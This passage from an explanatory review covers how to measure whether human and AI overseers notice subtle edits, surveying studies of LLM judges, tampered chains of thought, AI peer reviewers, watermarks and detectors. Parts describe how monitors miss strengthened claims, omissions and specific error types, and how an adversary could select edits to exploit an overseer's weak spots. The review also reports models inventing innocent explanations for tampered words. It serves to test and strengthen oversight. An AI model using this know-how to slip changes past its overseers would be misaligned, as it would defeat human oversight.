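| None (accepted edit, judged again) | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Neutral words replaced with synonyms | 28 | 12 | 31 |
| Opinion reversed | 92 | 86 | 94 |
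| Words garbled | 88 | 68 | 90 |
| Opinion made stronger or weaker | 82 | 32 | 84 |
| Minor fact changed | 24 | 12 | 30 |

Both judges rejected nearly all the reversals. They disagreed sharply about changes in the strength of an opinion, two-thirds of which gpt-oss let through.

Changed minor facts, the edits in the table most like Mrs Hale's dose, passed both judges 70 percent of the time. How poor that result is depends on which false-alarm rate is used. With the rate from the first row, the d′ for changed facts is about 0.5 for Qwen and 0.9 for gpt-oss. With the rate from the synonym swaps, it is zero or slightly below. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the edits in the first row had already passed once and so are unusually clean, while the synonym swaps had not been filtered this way. The verdicts are also weak evidence of what the judges noticed, because Klein's rule for accepting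 an edit allowed minor changes of meaning and some of the planted changes were trivial.

Qwen rejected more than a quarter of the synonym swaps, even though researchers expect these edits to be subtle. An older Qwen model rejected more than half of the synonym swaps in a set of restaurant reviews. The models often reported that the text had become less fluent or that the opinion had changed. Some of these rejections may be reasonable, since a reader might also object to a "bulky" glass of water.

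For the restaurant reviews, Klein also had labels from five crowd workers, who had recorded the opinions about food and service in each review before and after editing. gpt-oss's judgments of whether an edit had changed those opinions matched the majority of workers in 92 percent of 529 pairs, about as often as one worker matched the other four. The older Qwen model matched the majority less often, in 77 to 84 percent of pairs, mostly because it reported changes that the workers had not.

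### Missing passages

*AbsenceBench* (2025) gives a model a document and a copy with parts removed, and asks it to name the missing parts. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which reviews the results, models found inserted passages with an F1 score of 86.2 to 99.5 percent, depending on the type of document. Their scores fell by an average of 56.9 percent on omissions.

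The proposed explanation is that a language model relates each token to the other tokens in its input, a process called attention, and a deleted passage leaves no token to relate to. Results improved when a placeholder replaced the deleted text.

Similarity scores could not have predicted that a reviewer would find insertions easily but overlook omissions, because the scores don't depend on the direction of the edit. If removing a passage gives a cosine similarity of 0.97, adding that passage to the shorter text also gives 0.97. Edit distance is symmetric in the same way.

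The test makes the task easier in some respects by telling models that something is missing, showing them the complete document beside the shortened one, and using only simple deletions. Many reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, generated more than three times as much text as the document contained while searching for the omissions. Newer models may do better than those of 2025, but *AbsenceBench* warns that solving this task would not show that a model can recognise missing arguments or evidence.

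### Reviewing without the original

A missing passage should be harder to find when the reviewer has no complete version to compare. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tests this with clinical notes from which the researchers deleted known facts. In one example, a judge that assessed each note as a whole passed all three versions. A procedure that checked facts one at a time identified a missing fact, and a physician who did not know the verdicts agreed that the note lacked it. If someone deleted the line about warfarin from Mrs Hale's care plan, every remaining line could still be correct, so a reviewer would have to think of warfarin unprompted or work from a list of what the plan should contain.

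Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, studied a different problem: claims that go further than their evidence. They started with scientific sentences that stated only what the evidence supported. Some edits broadened the claim, for example from a method that may improve performance "in this basin" to one that may do so "in all basins". Others strengthened it, so that the method "substantially and consistently improves" performance. Three people checked that the edited sentences claimed too much. Seven AI judges then graded how well the sentences kept to the evidence, and the researchers counted how often an edit changed the verdict.

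Broadening a claim changed the judges' verdict 38.3 percent of the time, and strengthening it did so 26.2 percent of the time. Harmless edits to format, style or clause order changed the verdict 5.5 percent of the time. Treating the first two figures as hit rates and the third as the false-alarm rate gives a d′ of about 1.3 for broadened claims and 1.0 for strengthened ones. All seven judges did worse on strengthened claims than on broadened ones, though for one judge the difference was negligible.

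| Edit | Effect on the claim | Typical change in length (%) | Verdict changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" to "all", or similar | Broader | 3.2 | 44.5 |
| Extended to a neighbouring field | Broader | 8.8 | 44.5 |
| Condition removed | Stronger | 13.0 | 37.9 |
| Single observation stated as a general rule | Broader | 4.8 | 35.8 |
| Extended to a wider population | Broader | 7.0 | 29.9 |
| Word such as "markedly" added | Stronger | 4.3 | 23.5 |
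| Hedge such as "may" removed | Stronger | 4.2 | 21.0 |

How much an edit changed the text's length did not reliably predict whether the judges caught it. Changing "some" to "all" affected length the least, but was one of the two edits they caught most often. Removing a hedge changed length by only one percentage point more, and they caught it less than half as often. Across the seven kinds of edit, the rank correlation between change in length and detection is about 0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few data points.

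Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 56 percent of the overclaims, the most of the seven judges, and Llama 4 Scout on 9 percent, the fewest. As with people, hit rates alone are misleading because some judges also change their verdicts more often on harmless edits. DeepSeek V4 Flash caught 24.5 percent of the overclaims, far more than Llama, but it also changed its verdict on 9.4 percent of harmless edits, compared with Llama's 2.1 percent. Their d′ values, which account for both rates, are about 0.6 for DeepSeek and 0.7 for Llama. With only 96 harmless edits, that difference is too small to rank them, so DeepSeek's higher hit rate doesn't show that it is better at detecting overclaims. Most of the judges are small, inexpensive models, so a stronger one might catch more.

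People did not have the same trouble with strengthened claims. The three annotators saw both sentences beside the evidence, and for 90 percent of the strengthening edits and 81 percent of the broadening edits, a majority agreed that the edited sentence made a bigger claim. Some of the edits had failed to change the claim, so these figures are only approximate detection rates. The annotators also had an easier task than the judges because they could compare the two sentences.

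A model given the same advantage did badly. Chen and colleagues used it to check each pair of sentences before the annotators saw them, and it classified the claim as broader in 24.1 percent of the broadening edits and 8.8 percent of the strengthening ones. The model was instructed to judge whether the second sentence's "scope" was broader, narrower or the same. This may explain part of the difference between the two rates, because a claim that has only become more confident arguably has the same scope.

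In an earlier version of the procedure, the checking model rejected all 12 strengthening edits in one batch. Each time, it wrote that the text had changed but that the change didn't matter. An overseer that judged edits this way would notice that "may need a lower dose" had become "needs a lower dose" in a care plan, but would still approve it.

### Swapping a word while the model writes

Models also take their own text as input, since they write one token at a time and each new token depends on everything so far. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tampered with answers in progress. Whenever a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model had to continue from there. Nineteen open models with roughly 2 to 72 billion parameters answered 100 simple factual questions, each tested with 100 different words and the phrase "Mandela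 effect" as substitutes. Nobody told the models to look for errors. A jury of three of the 19 models then classified the replies.

The share of replies that remarked that a word was out of place ranged from 1 percent for Phi-4 and one version of Gemma 4 to 46 percent for Qwen2.5-14B and a small DeepSeek model. Fewer than 0.1 percent said that a word had been replaced. Most often, the reply became incoherent or fixated on the odd word, which happened in 62 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model. Many replies still gave the correct answer.

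Models that did comment usually made up an innocent explanation. One, asked for the capital of Australia, produced "Canoeberra" and corrected itself to Canberra. Another, asked how many letters the alphabet has, found "doormat" in its answer and told the user they had probably mistyped. A third said it had added the word "scarf" to be playful. By the definitions used for human readers, most of these models at best localised the error, and almost none suspected the right cause.

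Cetoli also measured surprisal over the eight tokens after each swap. In all 19 models, it was 0.06 to 0.54 nats higher than the average for an untampered answer to the same question (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The swap therefore disturbed every model's predictions, whether or not the reply mentioned it.

The size of the rise in surprisal did not predict how often a model would comment. The largest rise was in gpt-oss-20B, which flagged 13 percent of its replies. Mistral-Small-24B had the second largest and flagged 3 percent, while Qwen2.5-14B, with a rise of only 0.18, flagged 46 percent. Across all 19 models, the rank correlation between the rise in surprisal and the flagging rate was zero. This resembles the eye-movement finding that readers look longer at changed words they fail to report. Because the comparison is between models, surprisal could still predict which swaps a given model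 will mention.

The benchmark has no false-alarm rate because the jury classified only tampered replies. Cetoli tested only models that would run on a single graphics card, which excluded frontier models. The benchmark also replaced only one word. A stronger model could do much better if it were warned about tampering.

### Altered reasoning

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered the steps that reasoning models write before answering. They warned the models about possible changes and asked each one whether its reasoning had been altered. They tested gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B on questions from three sets of difficult science, mathematics and general-knowledge problems. They altered half of the reasoning texts, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

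Warned models did only modestly better than that, and the improvement was often not reliable. Even when the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning, most results on two of the three question sets were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Results were similar when the researchers replaced all of the reasoning with another model's. Models tended to do best when the researchers inserted a single irrelevant step.

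A similarity score would probably have ranked these edits in the wrong order. In the simplified model behind the dilution formula, with twenty steps and *c* = 0.3, deleting the second half gives a cosine of about 0.95, while adding one step unrelated to the rest gives 0.996. The added step changes the score far less, but the models found it easiest to detect. Real encoders could give different values, and Napa and colleagues did not calculate any.

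The inserted step seems to have been easy to find because it was irrelevant. When the researchers inserted a step that was relevant to the problem but did not follow from the one before, accuracy fell well below chance. In a separate test, they told the models what kind of change they had made and asked where it was. On general-knowledge questions, the models located an irrelevant inserted step 42.5 to 89.5 percent of the time, but a deleted or paraphrased step less than 10 percent of the time.

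Recognising its own style did not seem to help a model. Each model detected changes in another model's reasoning about as well as in its own, with no statistically significant differences. By contrast, the students missed more errors in essays they had just written, although they were looking for planted mistakes, while the models were looking for any alteration.

Without a warning, the models' accuracy was at chance. They may have been unable to tell the texts apart, or they may have been able to but flagged too few, since a model that never flags anything is right exactly half the time on such a test. The warning may therefore have made the models more likely to flag texts without making them better at detecting changes. Separate hit and false-alarm rates would help to show whether detection improved, but Napa and colleagues report overall accuracy.

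Closed frontier models are missing from this experiment too, because their developers don't let outside users insert altered reasoning. Napa and colleagues suspect these models would be the most accurate.

### Where people and models differ

Some edits are designed to be invisible to people. A zero-width space doesn't show on the page, and the Cyrillic letter "а" looks the same as the Latin "a". A model usually receives different tokens for the altered text, so it has at least some evidence of the change, but Cetoli's results suggest it might still not mention it. None of the experiments above used such characters, and the look-alikes in Merkhofer and colleagues' study were visibly different from the originals.

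Length probably affects human and AI reviewers for different reasons. A person needs more time to read a longer document and may tire or start to skim. A model can process the whole text at once, but Aksoy and colleagues cite earlier research in which models were worse at retrieving information from the middle of a long input. Their own experiment does not settle how length affects detection, because its longest texts had 19 sentences and the scores may have risen with length only because one sentence mattered less in a longer text. Neither this experiment nor the text-change experiments with people covered anything as long as a 200-page report.

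The wording of the task affects both people and models. It can change how readily people flag errors, as in the Moses experiments. For models, it can determine whether an edit counts as a change, as the STS scale did for and/or swaps and Klein's rule did for minor facts. A person given the same rule might also let a small factual change through. To show that models overlook an edit that people would catch, a researcher would have to ask both the same question, and few of these experiments did.

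### Do machine reactions follow the amount of editing?

Statistical detectors, another kind of automatic reader, estimate whether a machine wrote a text. They use a language model to calculate how probable each token is, and rely on machine-written text being more predictable on average or varying less in predictability from word to word. Detectors don't need the original text, so they can be used to test whether a machine's score for a text follows the amount of editing, although they don't look for errors.

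Luo, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection*, tested several detectors on 12 editing tasks, each with 300 pairs of texts. In some tasks, a model had polished, rewritten or completed human writing. In others, a person or a model had edited machine-written text to make it seem more human. For each pair, they divided the number of inserted, deleted and substituted tokens by the length of the longer version, then correlated this share with how far the detector's score had moved in the expected direction. The highest average rank correlation for any detector across the 12 tasks was 0.127.

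The kind of edit mattered much more than the amount. When people changed individual words in machine-written text, editing about a tenth of its length, the best detector ranked 77 percent of the pairs correctly. When GPT-4 rewrote human texts almost completely, the best detector ranked 49 percent correctly, no better than guessing. Llama-2 changed the texts slightly less than GPT-4 did, but one detector ranked 96 percent of those pairs correctly.

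In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a much closer relationship. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of the language model Llama-3-8B, using examples of human and machine writing. They then ran the probes on human texts that AI had polished to varying degrees. Scores from one type of probe correlated strongly with three measures of how much each text had changed, including cosine similarity, and scores from the other type correlated moderately.

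The two results are compatible. Quaremba and colleagues compared texts with light to heavy polishing, and a wide range tends to raise a correlation. All of their edits also moved human writing towards machine writing. Luo and colleagues calculated correlations within each task, where the amount of editing may have varied less, and some of their tasks added typing errors or other noise. The two studies also used different detectors.

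Even the strong correlation doesn't show that cosine similarity predicts what an overseer will notice. Heavier AI polishing moves a text further from its original and makes it more like machine writing, so in a collection of polished texts, the scores of a machine-writing detector should correlate with cosine similarity. But changing "5 mg" to "8 mg" in a care plan doesn't make it read more like machine writing. The other measures of change also correlated strongly with the probe's scores, so the result doesn't favor embeddings over a count of changed characters.

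Of the experiments described here, only the one by Quaremba and colleagues is known to have compared cosine similarity with a machine's response to edited text. The experiments on judges and on altered reasoning sorted edits by type, and Cetoli measured surprisal. None of them directly tests whether an AI reviewer misses more of the edits that score as more similar to the original.

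## How to measure the subtlety of an edit

The surest way to find out whether an overseer will notice an edit is to test that overseer. An edit's *subtlety* can then be defined as the chance that a specific overseer misses it under stated conditions. If a ward's reviewers approve 7 of 10 care plans with a slightly changed dose, the subtlety of such edits is about 0.7 for those reviewers, though it might be much lower for a pharmacist.

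This figure should be reported with a false-alarm rate. Morris and colleagues suggested that an altered text counts as unsuspicious if no more than a chosen share of judges flag it. Dyrmishi and colleagues offer a natural choice for that share, the rate at which the same readers flag unaltered texts.

### Fixing the overseer and the task

The tester should first record who or what the overseer is (for a model, the exact version, prompt and settings), what it must decide, whether it has the original, how much time it gets, and any warning it receives about alterations. Each of these can change the result even when the edits, and therefore their similarity scores, stay the same.

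In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers and had two older open models review them. The models found 12.1 percent of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2 percent when the prompt also told them to cross-check the paper's claims.

The choice of model can affect error detection more than the prompt does. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent astrophysics and machine learning papers. Given the same prompt, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found.

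An overseer's judgments also depend on what it sees. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models on checking medical-physics calculations, such as the machine settings for a radiation treatment. Half of the calculations had one planted error. The open model gpt-oss-20b wrongly rejected 5 percent of the correct calculations when it saw a colleague's full working, but 39 percent when it saw only the final result.

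Earlier work in the same session can also affect an AI checker's judgments. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reports that AI checkers were less likely to report errors when their input included previous rounds of checking and repair. In one model, false alarms fell by 6.5 percentage points and detection by 1.2. A tester should either start a new session for every text or reproduce the sequence the overseer would see in practice.

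Overseers should also know as much about how common alterations are as they would in real work. By Bayes' rule, a reader told that 80 percent of the texts are altered should put the odds that any given text is altered 16 times higher than a reader told 20 percent. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses this factor of 16 as a benchmark for how strongly language models respond to a stated share of AI-written texts.

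### Planting the edits

A useful test covers several kinds of edit, such as changed numbers, reversals, misspellings and omissions, in several sizes and places. Zubeldia and colleagues kept one clean copy of each paper and made three faulty ones. Each faulty copy had four errors, one each in citations, numbers, mathematics and general issues. Across the three copies, each category had one subtle error, one clear error and one blatant error. This let them compare levels of severity within the same paper while keeping the number of errors in each copy low.

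Each human reader should see only one version of a text, because seeing a second version would reveal the edit. One group can read Mrs Hale's plan with the wrong dose and another patient's plan unedited, while a second group reads Mrs Hale's original plan and an edited version of the other patient's.

The tester also needs to know whether an overseer could catch each edit at all. Alharbi left evidence against every planted error elsewhere in the paper, and Nusrat used only errors that moved the final result outside an accepted tolerance. If the overseer has no original to compare against, a wrong dose that nothing else in the care plan contradicts would fail Alharbi's requirement. Such edits still belong in the test, but they need a separate row in the results because closer reading would not help anyone find them.

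Discarding edits before a test changes what the hit rate measures. *FLAWS* (2025), a collection of scientific papers with planted errors, used a language model to filter out any error that an AI reviewer would probably find more than about 20 percent of the time. Low hit rates on the remaining errors are partly a result of that filter, so a tester should report how many edits were removed and why.

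If the untouched texts are all bland, an overseer can do well by flagging anything unusual, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors. An untouched text may also contain a real mistake, so Zubeldia and colleagues checked whether reviewers' criticism of an untouched text was right before counting it as a false alarm.

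Planted errors can also be faulty. After the tests, Nusrat found seven in which the supposedly wrong result was the correct value for a different quantity, such as the machine setting for a whole course of treatment instead of one session. Reading a sample of the misses would expose problems like this.

### Recording the answers

The minimum is to ask reviewers whether a text has been changed. Cetoli notes that models tend to say yes to this question, so it is essential to include untouched texts. Asking where the change is and what it consists of gives further protection against false reports. In Alharbi's experiment, half of the reviews written without access to a paper's figures described those figures anyway, so a vague complaint is weak evidence that a reviewer found anything. Alharbi counted an error as found only if the review identified both where it was and what was wrong. A language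 model applied this rule, and a person who rechecked 63 of its decisions agreed with 92 percent of them.

Overseers should also rate their confidence that each text has been altered. The tester can then calculate the AUC, which is how often an overseer is more suspicious of a randomly chosen altered text than of a randomly chosen untouched one. The AUC converts to d′ by the same formula as the share of correct choices between two texts, d′ = √2 × z(AUC), so an AUC of 0.80 gives a d′ of 1.19.

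A separate measure, the *criterion*, describes where the overseer draws the line between flagging and passing a text. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formula:

*c* = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

A positive *c* means the overseer is reluctant to flag. For the two invented reviewers, *c* is −0.55 for Ana, who flags most texts, and 0.82 for Ben, who flags few.

Small tests often produce hit rates of exactly 1 or false-alarm rates of exactly 0, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of texts before calculating each rate. An overseer who flags all of 20 altered texts and none of 40 untouched ones then has a hit rate of 20.5/21, a false-alarm rate of 0.5/41, and a d′ of about 4.2.

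Results should appear separately for each kind of edit and each overseer. The table shows the share of planted errors that three models found in the astrophysics papers when Zubeldia and colleagues asked them only for a referee report.

| Model | Citations (%) | Numbers (%) | Mathematics (%) | General issues (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 80 | 74 | 67 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 56 | 33 | 49 | 37 |
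| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 13 | 2 | 27 | 12 |

Citation errors were subtle for both GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but number errors were subtle only for Gemini. Newer models have replaced these, but the pattern shows why an overall rate is not enough to measure subtlety.

### Testing whether a similarity score predicts noticing

Once the tester knows which edits an overseer noticed, the first step in checking a similarity score is to plot the share of edits noticed against the score. The table shows this relationship for an invented test of 240 edits, half of which introduce awkward wording and half of which change a fact.

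| Similarity score | Awkward wording noticed | Changed facts noticed | All edits noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.90 | 40 of 50 | 5 of 10 | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 32 of 40 | 10 of 20 | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| 0.95 to 0.98 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 40 | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Above 0.98 | 8 of 10 | 25 of 50 | 33 of 60 (55%) |

The last column seems to offer modest support for the score. Another summary, the *ROC curve*, plots the share of noticed edits that score below each possible cut-off against the share of missed edits that do. The area under this curve is the chance that a randomly chosen noticed edit scores lower than a randomly chosen missed one, counting ties as half. Here the area is about 0.60, give or take 0.07, if edits in the same row count as ties.

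But the score adds no information once we know the kind of edit. The overseer notices 80 percent of the awkward wording and 50 percent of the changed facts in every row. The overall rate falls only because awkward edits tend to score lower in this test. Within either kind, the area under the curve is exactly 0.5, so a researcher who picked the highest-scoring change of fact would get an edit no harder to notice than any other change of fact.

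Real data are less tidy, and several influences overlap. Long documents raise the score through dilution, for instance, and may also tire the reader. A regression can separate such influences. If *p* is the chance that a given reader notices a given edit, a suitable model is

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × score + *b*₂ × surprisal + *b*₃ × position + *b*₄ × length + edit type + reader + text.

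The reader term accounts for some people or models noticing more edits in general, and the text term accounts for every edit being easier to spot in some documents. The coefficient *b*₁ measures what the score adds when everything else is equal. If *b*₁ were −20, raising the similarity by 0.01 would multiply the odds of noticing by about 0.82. In the invented test, *b*₁ would be zero once the model included edit type.

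A score might also predict whether reviewers notice synonym swaps but not changed numbers. The tester can check this by letting *b*₁ differ between kinds of edit. A coefficient can also be statistically reliable but too small to be useful. To check this, the tester can fit the model with and without the score, then compare how well the two versions predict which edits reviewers notice in texts that neither was fitted to.

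Researchers already use similar models. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) predicted readers' suspicion of AI use from writing style, with a separate term for each participant. Alharbi's regression grouped reviews of the same planted error because those reviews are not independent evidence.

### How many edits a test needs

In the invented test, the overseer noticed 33 of the 60 edits that scored above 0.98. The 95 percent margin of error for a share *p* of *n* edits is approximately

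1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which makes the result 55 percent, give or take 13 points. The true rate could be anywhere from 42 to 68 percent, so the test cannot even establish that the overseer misses fewer than half of such edits. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 380 edits.

This assumes that the edits are independent. If the 60 edits came from 12 documents, five in each, and noticing had a correlation of 0.2 within a document, the margin would grow by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.2) to 17 points. Zubeldia and colleagues allow for this by calculating their margins from resampled whole papers, not single errors. Adding readers makes the rate more precise for these particular edits, but we learn little from it about edits in other documents.

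### When alterations are rare

Suppose someone has altered 100 of an organisation's 100,000 documents. If the organisation's reviewers perform like the judges who read TextFooler's sentences for Morris and colleagues, they will have a hit rate of 57 percent and a false-alarm rate of 18.6 percent. They would flag 57 altered documents and about 18,581 untouched ones, so only 0.3 percent of their flags would be right.

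A flag multiplies the odds that a text is altered by the reviewer's hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is about 3.1 here. If the starting odds are 1 to 999, seven such reviewers would have to flag the same document independently before it was more likely than not to be altered.

The next table compares these judges with four of the models that Nusrat asked to check a colleague's final result. The tasks are quite different, so the table doesn't rank people against models.

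| Overseer | Hit rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | Flags that are right if 1 text in 100 is altered (%) | Flags that are right if 1 in 1,000 is altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 2 | 34 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99 | 4 | 20 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99 | 10.7 | 9 | 0.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 96 | 38.7 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Judges of TextFooler's edits | 57 | 18.6 | 3 | 0.3 |

The four models have almost the same hit rate, so nearly all the difference between them comes from false alarms. False alarms can also do damage if someone acts on them. All 16 false alarms from Claude Sonnet 5.5 included a "corrected" value that was wrong.

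Low false-alarm rates are hard to measure. An overseer that raises no false alarms in *n* untouched texts could still have a true rate of up to about 3/*n*, which is 2 percent for the 150 correct calculations that most of Nusrat's models checked in each format. If one calculation in 100 were wrong, the best estimates of the share of alarms that would be right are 20 to 100 percent for the five strongest checkers, with cautious lower bounds of only 10 to 28 percent.

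Much larger samples of unaltered documents are sometimes easy to get. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes a scanner that looks for instructions hidden in documents to manipulate AI reviewers. The scanner flagged three of 3,257 accepted conference papers, all wrongly, for a false-alarm rate of about 0.09 percent (95 percent interval roughly 0.02 to 0.27 percent). If one document in 1,000 is altered, reviewers with a 57 percent hit rate would need a false-alarm rate below 0.06 percent for half their flags to be right. Demonstrating a rate that low would take about 5,300 unaltered documents with no false alarms.

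### Edits selected to pass the test

A similarity score that predicts whether readers notice ordinary edits can fail once someone uses it to choose edits. Suppose that, among 1,000 ordinary edits that score above 0.98, 900 are close synonyms and 100 are misspellings. Readers notice 20 percent of the synonyms and 90 percent of the misspellings, or 27 percent overall. An attacker then looks for edits above 0.98 that also get past a spam filter. If 2 percent of the synonyms and 40 percent of the misspellings get past it, the attacker has 18 synonyms and 40 misspellings. Readers who notice each kind at the same rates as before will notice 68 percent of these edits. The overall rate rises because the search favours misspellings, for which a high score is misleading.

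An overseer's own record can mislead in the same way. GPT-6 Luna caught 90 percent of the errors when Nusrat showed it a colleague's full working. Nusrat then tested one error, a missing correction for distance from the radiation source, in 20 calculations. Luna accepted at least 16 of them, even though it applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations. Anyone who wanted to get errors past Luna could search for weaknesses like this one, which its average detection rate would not reveal.

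The final measurement therefore needs edits that nobody has used to choose a threshold, adjust a prompt or train the overseer. Nusrat publishes one set of problems for development and generates the test set from a secret key. If the test set leaks, a new key can generate a replacement. If an adversary may be searching for weaknesses, the new edits should come from a similar search, because a random sample would contain too few edits that exploit them.

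### Predictors trained on suspicion

Morris and colleagues suggested training a classifier to stand in for human judges, and the suspicion predictor of Tonni and colleagues is a step toward this. Its predictions don't match people's ratings closely enough to establish whether a particular edit is subtle, but such a predictor could rank thousands of candidate edits with little effort, so that people can spend their time on the most informative ones.

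The predictor was trained on crowd workers' ratings of film reviews, so it would need new human ratings before use on care plans, on rewrites by current models, or as a substitute for AI overseers. Tonni and colleagues also used the predictor to choose edits, and some of these scored as less suspicious than the untouched original. This could be a real improvement, since some originals do read oddly, or the search may have selected edits that the predictor scored incorrectly. New human ratings would distinguish between these explanations.

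*MixDetect* (2026) estimates which words in a text an AI has edited, rather than predicting suspicion. It warns that these estimates may vary with the subject, writing style and editing model, and that nobody should base a serious decision about authorship on them alone. A reviewer could use them to decide where to look first, though they don't show whether an edited sentence is wrong.

### When the original is available

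If an organisation has a trustworthy copy of the original, a comparison program can list every change, including invisible characters and look-alike letters. An organisation that cannot keep the full text can store a cryptographic fingerprint of each paragraph, a short code that almost certainly changes if any character does. A mismatch shows which paragraph to examine, but not its original wording.

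The overseer then has to judge which changes matter, so its hit rate becomes the share of harmful changes it flags, and its false-alarm rate becomes the share of harmless changes it flags. To calculate these rates, the tester needs someone who knows the subject to rate how harmful each edit is, separately from how subtle it is.

*INVAR-Agri* (2026) measures this kind of judgement on farm machinery manuals in 24 languages, which cannot be compared exactly because each version uses different words. It planted errors in numbers, units, negations and obligations, and made harmless edits as well. With one method, extra training raised a model's detection of the errors from 19 to 91 percent and lowered its false alarms on harmless edits from 32 to 13 percent. With a second method, which translated the text back and compared it by fixed rules, the same training lowered detection from 81 to 65 percent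 and raised false alarms from 26 to 32 percent. Detection of weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should", fell from 94 to 30 percent. An organisation that updates its overseer should therefore repeat the whole test, even if the update is meant to improve it.

### Watermarks for text without a stored original

A *watermark* is a hidden statistical pattern that a language model leaves in text while generating it. It can reveal later edits even if nobody kept the original. *Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking* (Xie, Siddeek and colleagues, 2025) presents a watermark designed for this purpose. In its simplest form, a secret key divides the model's vocabulary into two groups, A and B, and the program makes the model favour tokens from each group alternately. Someone with the key can check whether the text still follows the pattern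 ABAB and look for edits where it breaks.

To test this, the researchers had another model insert misinformation into 139 watermarked texts by changing at most six words in each. Their method located 81 percent of one-token edits to within three tokens, and 91 to 92 percent of longer ones. The shortest edits, which a similarity score would tend to rate as closest to the original, were the hardest to find. The method detects breaks in a pattern rather than changes in meaning, so it misses a replacement from the expected group. Deleting two neighbouring tokens also leaves the alternation intact, although a longer pattern over four groups catches many such deletions.

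The researchers set the false-alarm rate at 10 percent of token positions, not 10 percent of texts. A false flag counts against every position within three tokens of it, so this rate allows roughly one false flag per 100 tokens. Most unedited texts of that length could therefore contain one. A usable system for long documents would need a much stricter threshold, which would miss more edits.

There are also theoretical limits on finding where a watermark survives in an edited text. Blanchet, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied a different watermark in *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts*. They proved that reliably identifying even some of the surviving positions is harder than establishing that any survive. They also proved that methods that judge each position by its own evidence cannot sort every position correctly, however long the text. One reason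 is that a highly predictable word carries almost no watermark evidence, even if nobody has changed it.

Blanchet and colleagues report that Google watermarks Gemini's text and that Anthropic has begun to watermark text from new Claude models. A watermark can only help with text that such a model wrote, and only someone with the key can check it. It would not reveal a wrong dose that the model itself wrote into the care plan.

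### Remaining uses for cosine scores

Cosine similarity is still useful for organising a test. A tester can sort candidate edits into bands by score and sample from each, as in the invented example, so that the test includes both close and distant changes. A low cutoff can also remove drastic rewrites, such as one that replaces Mrs Hale's plan with a recipe, before anyone reads them. Passing the cutoff should only make an edit eligible for the test. Anyone who reports the scores should name the encoder and state the length of the texts.

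Word overlap may be a better measure of how much a text has changed than embedding similarity. *SAGE* (2025) inserted or removed varying amounts of text and compared each measure's response with a formula, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In one of these tests, two widely used OpenAI encoders scored 0.74 to 0.81, while *Jaccard similarity*, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either, scored 0.94 to 0.97. The comparison favours word overlap, because the formula, 1 − *p*/(1 + *p*) for an added share *p*, is exactly what Jaccard similarity gives when every added word is new and no word repeats. Still, a tester who wants to control the size of edits needs a measure that behaves this way, and word overlap also takes less computation and is easier to explain.
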